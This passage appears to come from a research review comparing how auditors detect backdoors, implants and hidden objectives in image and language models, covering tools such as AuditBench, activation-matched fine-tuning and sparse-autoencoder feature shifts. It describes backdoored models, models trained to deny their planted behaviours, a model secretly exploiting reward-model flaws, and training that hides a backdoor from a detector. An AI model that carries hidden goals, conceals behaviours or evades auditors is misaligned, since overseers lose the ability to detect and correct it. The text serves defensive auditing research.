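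Another new tool is the natural language autoencoder, in which one model turns an activation into a written description and a second tries to rebuild the activation from it, so the description has to preserve the information. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation that causes dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) gives the success rate as 12% to 15%, four to five times that of the baselines but still low. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that these tools improved on every auditing test early in training, but longer training made them worse on some.

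*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains between 3% and 25% of a model's parameters until the model shows a chosen behaviour, and records how much training this takes. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form learns it faster than one that doesn't. The tests covered seven AuditBench models and also behaviours that had arisen naturally in open models, a case most of this research leaves out. The auditor has to choose the behaviour in advance, so the method can only check for behaviours the auditor already suspects.

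## What carries over to auditing language models

The agent in AuditBench had less to start from than most auditors in the image experiments. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Audit question | What the auditor had | Access | Result | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojans in image classifiers | What triggers this label? | The target label and eight possible triggers | White-box | People chose the right trigger 49% of the time | People almost never recognised style triggers |
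| T2IShield | Does this prompt set off an implant, and which word is the trigger? | Triggered prompts and labelled examples of known implants | White-box | Average F1 of 88.9% on two implants | False alarms on about 23% of clean prompts for one implant |
| Dynamic Attention Analysis | Does this prompt set off an implant? | Triggered prompts and other versions of the same implants | White-box | Average AUC of 87.67% on five implants | Scores varied widely between research groups |
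| Causal tracing and LocoGen | Which components carry it? | The concept's name | White-box | Found layers that control ordinary concepts | Untested on implants |
| Probes of erased models | Does the model still carry this concept? | The concept's name | White-box | Brought concepts back in most pictures after UCE | A failed search doesn't prove that the concept is gone |
| PAIA | Did fine-tuning add this concept? | About ten pictures and the base model | White-box | 92% accuracy | Too many false alarms across 1,000 candidates |
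| TRACER | Which concepts did somebody erase? | The original model and a list containing the answer | White-box | Exactly right for at least 90% of models | Names a concept even if nobody erased one |
| SAE-Audit | Does the model still carry this concept? | The concept's name and the original model | White-box | Recovered 37 of 67 combinations at best | The probe itself adds information about the concept |
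| Language models from Sheshadri and colleagues | What did someone implant? | The knowledge that something was there, and ten guesses | Black-box for the best tool | A correct guess in 58.0% of runs | No clean models, so no false-alarm rate |

Only the auditor in the last row comes close to blind discovery. The others all began with a target, a triggered prompt, a name or a list. The percentages are not comparable, because PAIA's 92% is for a yes-or-no question and the agent's 58.0% is for an open one.

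The tools are unlikely to work on language models without changes. TrojAI's teams worked on both images and text, and Reese and colleagues report that a detection technique that works in one domain often fails in the other. The teams could keep the same broad approach, but adapting it took significant work. Four general findings from the image experiments are more likely to carry over.

### Internal signs of a trigger

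In image models, a trigger can make the attention maps of different words look alike or change more slowly. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* presents evidence of similar signs in six language models. The researchers planted backdoors that made the models obey harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, misjudge the sentiment of a text or give dangerous advice to users from one country.

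They gave identical triggered prompts to the clean and backdoored versions of a model and encoded both sets of activations with a sparse autoencoder. For each feature i, they computed the average shift

Δᵢ = average of (z_backdoored,ᵢ − z_clean,ᵢ)

and kept the ten features with the largest shifts in either direction. Because the prompts are the same, the shifts must come from the changed weights. They could still reflect fine-tuning in general, since the researchers did not subtract the shift on ordinary prompts.

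In Qwen3-8B, five features were in the top ten for at least two of three backdoors. Suppressing one of them reduced the success rate of a different backdoor, which made the model misjudge sentiment, by 96%. For a similar backdoor planted by editing the weights directly, the reduction was only 42%. EvilEdit, which also edits weights directly, is one of the hardest implants for image detectors to catch. These two cases suggest, but don't establish, that how someone plants an association affects how well a detector transfers.

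The researchers then trained a classifier on features from one backdoor and applied it unchanged to the others. Its AUROC was between 60% and 81%, depending on the model. The best single feature scored between 70% and 87%, but an auditor without triggered prompts may not know which feature that is. T2IShield also transferred only partly from one implant to another.

Other studies suggest that a trigger may not look abnormal. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reports that some attention heads that respond to triggers in the Gaperon models also process French or German in ordinary text. A detector might therefore register only a switch of language. Antoun and colleagues included ordinary translation requests among their control prompts so that they would not mistake a French feature for a trigger feature.

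*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that adding a trigger to a harmful prompt made its internal representation resemble that of a harmless prompt. This is a worse case for anomaly detection, because a detector that flags unusual activity could miss the prompt. Triggers do leave internal signs in language models, but an auditor can't assume what form those signs take.

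### The best layer to edit

A feature that detects a trigger may not control the behaviour, as the Gaperon models showed. In one set of tests by Antoun and colleagues, the best features detected the French and German triggers equally well, but adding a feature to clean prompts produced French in up to 95% of cases and German in at most 7%.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the link between localization and editing on 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, already knew. They first ran causal tracing on each fact, with noise added to the subject, and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned when they restored the feed-forward outputs of five adjacent layers:

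tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_clean − p_noised)

In one example, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the location of the Space Needle, and 0.001 after the noise. If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.47, the tracing effect would be 0.51.

Next, they edited each fact at different layers with ROME, which changes one feed-forward matrix by the same kind of formula as ReFACT. They scored the edit by how far it raised the probability of a new, false answer:

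rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Tracing was a poor guide to where to edit, because facts with a large tracing effect at a layer were generally no easier to change there. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

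Part of the reason may be that tracing had little variation to explain, since ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from other layers. Causal tracing shows where information about a fact passes during a run, but editing requires knowing where a change will alter the answer. Causal tracing and LocoGen gave different results for Stable Diffusion for much the same reason.

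The evidence from image models supports tracing slightly more, since DiffQuickFix worked at the text-encoder layer that tracing had found. But ReFACT worked at other layers of the same encoder.

Successful edits are also poor evidence of where a behaviour is stored, as Wang and Veitch found in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025). They selected the 16 of a language model's 1,024 attention heads that best separated true answers from false ones. A simple edit to these heads made the model more truthful, but editing random heads this way mostly did not. When they optimised the edit for each location, editing random heads often worked just as well. They also tried editing 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and for five of them the edit was about as effective as fine-tuning the whole model.

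Some later work defends localization. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that the kind of localization matters. Tracing an output can lead to the components that format stored knowledge as an answer, but edits to the components that retrieve the knowledge hold up better when a question is asked differently. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) still uses causal tracing to choose which layers to change.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) connects the two fields by studying language models that write text by filling in hidden words over several steps. Park and Jo found that tracing leads to the same region as in ordinary language models, the early-to-middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject. The best layers to edit only partly overlapped with this region, so they chose layers by testing edits directly. Edits worked for one-token answers but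 often failed for longer ones, because the model passed through half-filled states that the edit had not covered. An edit in a good location can therefore still fail during generation, as LocoEdit did on DeepFloyd.

### Comparison with a clean model

The case for comparing a suspect model with a clean one is stronger. AMDET and the winning teams in the image-classifier competition all used a clean model, and in language models comparison can help even when the auditor has neither a trigger nor the exact original model.

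Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a public model that they assume is clean. They fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal activity but not its hidden behaviour. They then score new prompts by how much the two models still differ:

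score = Σ over layers (1 − cosine similarity of the two activations)

If the two activations at one layer are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), their cosine similarity is 0.8, so the layer adds 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 to the total. It would add 0 if the activations pointed in the same direction.

One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of prompts. A group that only mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above average, and one about obsession with fictional franchises scored 2.7 above, though neither contained the real trigger. T2IShield can only assess the prompts it receives, but with this scoring method a prompt on a related subject can give the auditor a clue to the trigger.

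The researchers also tried to hide this backdoor by training the suspect model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. At the strongest setting, the Harry Potter group fell to 86th place, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time.

The method helps less when a trigger has no related subjects, as with a random string or the invisible character in BadT2I. The researchers also deliberately placed a few of the 518 groups near the triggers, which makes the test easier than a real search. When they tested a DeepSeek model they suspected of political censorship, no relevant group ranked in the top ten. They caution that a difference from the clean model can't show that someone planted it, because ordinary training also makes models differ.

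An auditor may not need access to activations. *Diff Mining* uses only the model's next-token scores before and after fine-tuning, and counts how often each token is among those whose scores rose most. The method found more relevant tokens than the activation differences in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, even when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as text about the planted subject. It requires both versions of the model to use the same tokenizer.

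The finding that comparison helps therefore carries over well, and so does its main limitation, that an implant present in both versions cancels out.

### Suppressed but still there

The image experiments showed that UCE and ESD can stop a prompt from producing a concept that the model can still draw. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in language models, but they knew which weights held the information. They trained models on the personal details of invented people, and training on each group of people changed only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied three methods for removing the details.

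The best of these, SimNPO, suppressed email addresses almost as well as a method given the location of the right weights, but it mostly changed the wrong ones. Its AUC for separating the weights that held the addresses from the others was 51.5%, close to chance, compared with 91.5% for the method given the location.

Boglioni and colleagues next fine-tuned the models briefly on other people's details, then asked again for the removed details. Many email addresses returned after the two weaker methods, fewer after SimNPO, and fewest after the method that changed the right weights. But for phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as that method did, so changing the right weights isn't always necessary. Ordinary training also doesn't confine facts to a random 5% of the weights.

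In AuditBench, training against confession made the models less likely to admit their planted behaviours, but all of them still showed those behaviours more strongly than the original Llama did. This is partly by design, because Sheshadri and colleagues included examples of the behaviours in that training. The result shows that a model can deny a behaviour and still have it, but not how often a behaviour would survive such training if nothing were done to preserve it.

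Testing a repair with only the original trigger may not be enough either. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that trigger words other than those used in training also produced harmful replies. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem, since a repaired model may still have undiscovered weaknesses.

### What an image makes easier

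The attention-based image detectors have no direct counterpart in an ordinary language model. In a diffusion model, a person can compare a word's cross-attention map with the object in the picture. A language model's attention links words to earlier words, so there is no picture to check it against. An auditor can see that the model drew on a certain word but may not know whether it should have.

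Ordinary language models also have no denoising steps to monitor. Masked diffusion language models do have them, so it would be natural to try detectors such as Dynamic Attention Analysis on those models.

A picture also shows its content at once. If a prompt about boats produces Rick Astley, one picture is enough to raise suspicion. A language model that leans towards one country's interests, however, may give answers that each look reasonable. Suppose a neutral model would favour the country in 50% of close policy questions and the suspect model favours it in 60%. An auditor would need about 190 answers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If only one conversation in 100 raises such a question, collecting those answers would take about 19,000 ordinary conversations.

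### From an association to an objective

A hidden objective differs from an association in more than the number of situations it affects. Three language models that all favour the same coffee company illustrate this.

The first model recommends the company whenever a prompt contains a certain made-up word. A trigger and a target fully describe this behaviour, and breaking the link between them removes the behaviour.

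The second has a brand preference and recommends the company whenever somebody asks about coffee. No single word triggers the recommendation, but the answers all name the company, so an auditor could find the preference by counting brand names.

The third has the goal of increasing the company's sales. It might recommend the company to one user, leave a failed hygiene inspection out of a summary for another, and write someone else a search program that ranks the company's cafés first. These outputs are connected by their effect on sales, not by a shared word or subject.

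An association has the form "if the input has feature t, produce output y". An objective instead selects the action a that does most for a goal G in situation s:

a* = the action with the highest expected value of G, given s

The same goal can therefore lead to opposite outputs. The numbers below are invented effects on sales.

| Situation | Recommend the company | Stay neutral |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants a suggestion | +3 | 0 |
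| The user distrusts recommendations | −2 | 0 |

The model with the brand preference recommends the company in both situations, while the model with the goal recommends it in the first and stays neutral in the second. An auditor who suspects a goal could therefore create situations in which the model's usual behaviour would work against that goal. If the model changes its behaviour in ways that keep serving the goal, that is evidence of an objective.

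The test can miss a goal if the model is too poor at predicting consequences to change course. It can also give a false positive, because a model with enough separate associations could imitate an objective in any fixed set of tests. Such a model would behave differently from one with an objective only in new situations.

This difference also affects repairs. Erasing the brand name might fix the second model, but the third could still leave out bad news about the company. But the third model might base all its behavior toward the company on one internal estimate of what helps it. A white-box tool could in principle find that estimate even though the outputs have nothing obvious in common. The closest test so far used the Claude Haiku 3.5 model with a hidden motivation, and natural language autoencoders seldom led to the right answer.

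### Brands and demographics in ordinary pictures

The nearest equivalent in image models is an implant that changes which brands or demographics appear in response to ordinary prompts. One implant could associate coffee cups with a company's logo, so that "a woman drinking coffee" produces a cup with that logo. Another could associate the word "doctor" with men. Neither needs a strange character or unusual phrase to trigger it, and the pictures still match their prompts.

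An auditor may be able to spot the logo in a single picture, but needs many pictures to detect a change in how often the model draws doctors as men. If the original model drew 70% of doctors as men and the altered one drew 85%, the auditor would need about 120 pictures from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Auditing a language model for a political leaning is similar, because the leaning may only be detectable across many responses.

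Several of the detectors described earlier would probably struggle here. If an auditor sets up SET or TNC-Detect by running the suspect model on clean prompts about coffee and doctors, the detector will treat the implant as normal. Haselhorst and colleagues describe the same limitation for language models, where the clean model learns to copy the hidden behaviour if ordinary prompts trigger it, and the difference between the two models disappears.

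Even so, these implants are associations. The logo appears on the cup whether or not it helps the company, and the image model doesn't switch to another way of promoting the brand when the logo would put people off.

### How many tested behaviours are objectives?

The gap between the two fields may be smaller than this suggests, because many hidden behaviours tested in language models are close to associations. In AuditBench, flattery appears in every conversation, and contextual optimism appears when the user works at Anthropic, which is much like a trigger. The secret loyalty to Russia looks more like an objective, but an agent succeeds if it describes the slant in the model's answers, even if it doesn't show that the model would change its methods if the slant stopped helping Russia.

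The reply is largely right about current benchmarks, which makes the image results more relevant to them. It also means that success on these benchmarks is weaker evidence that a method can find real objectives.

The best example is the language model with 52 planted biases, which all serve the single aim of exploiting flaws in reward models. *Diff Mining* notes that some human teams failed to solve this audit after tens of hours. Its method found words related to about a third of the biases in one pass, which would give an auditor a useful start. But an auditor could list many of the biases without recognising their shared aim, as happened with the introspection adapter.

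Researchers could test the difference with two models that behave alike on ordinary prompts. They would train one to mention a brand whenever its product comes up, and reward the other for sales in simulated conversations where mentioning the brand sometimes loses sales. Before the audit, they would check in new situations that only the second model changes its approach when that would raise sales. Auditors would then have to say which model had the objective. A third model with no planted behaviour would show how often auditors report an objective that isn't there.
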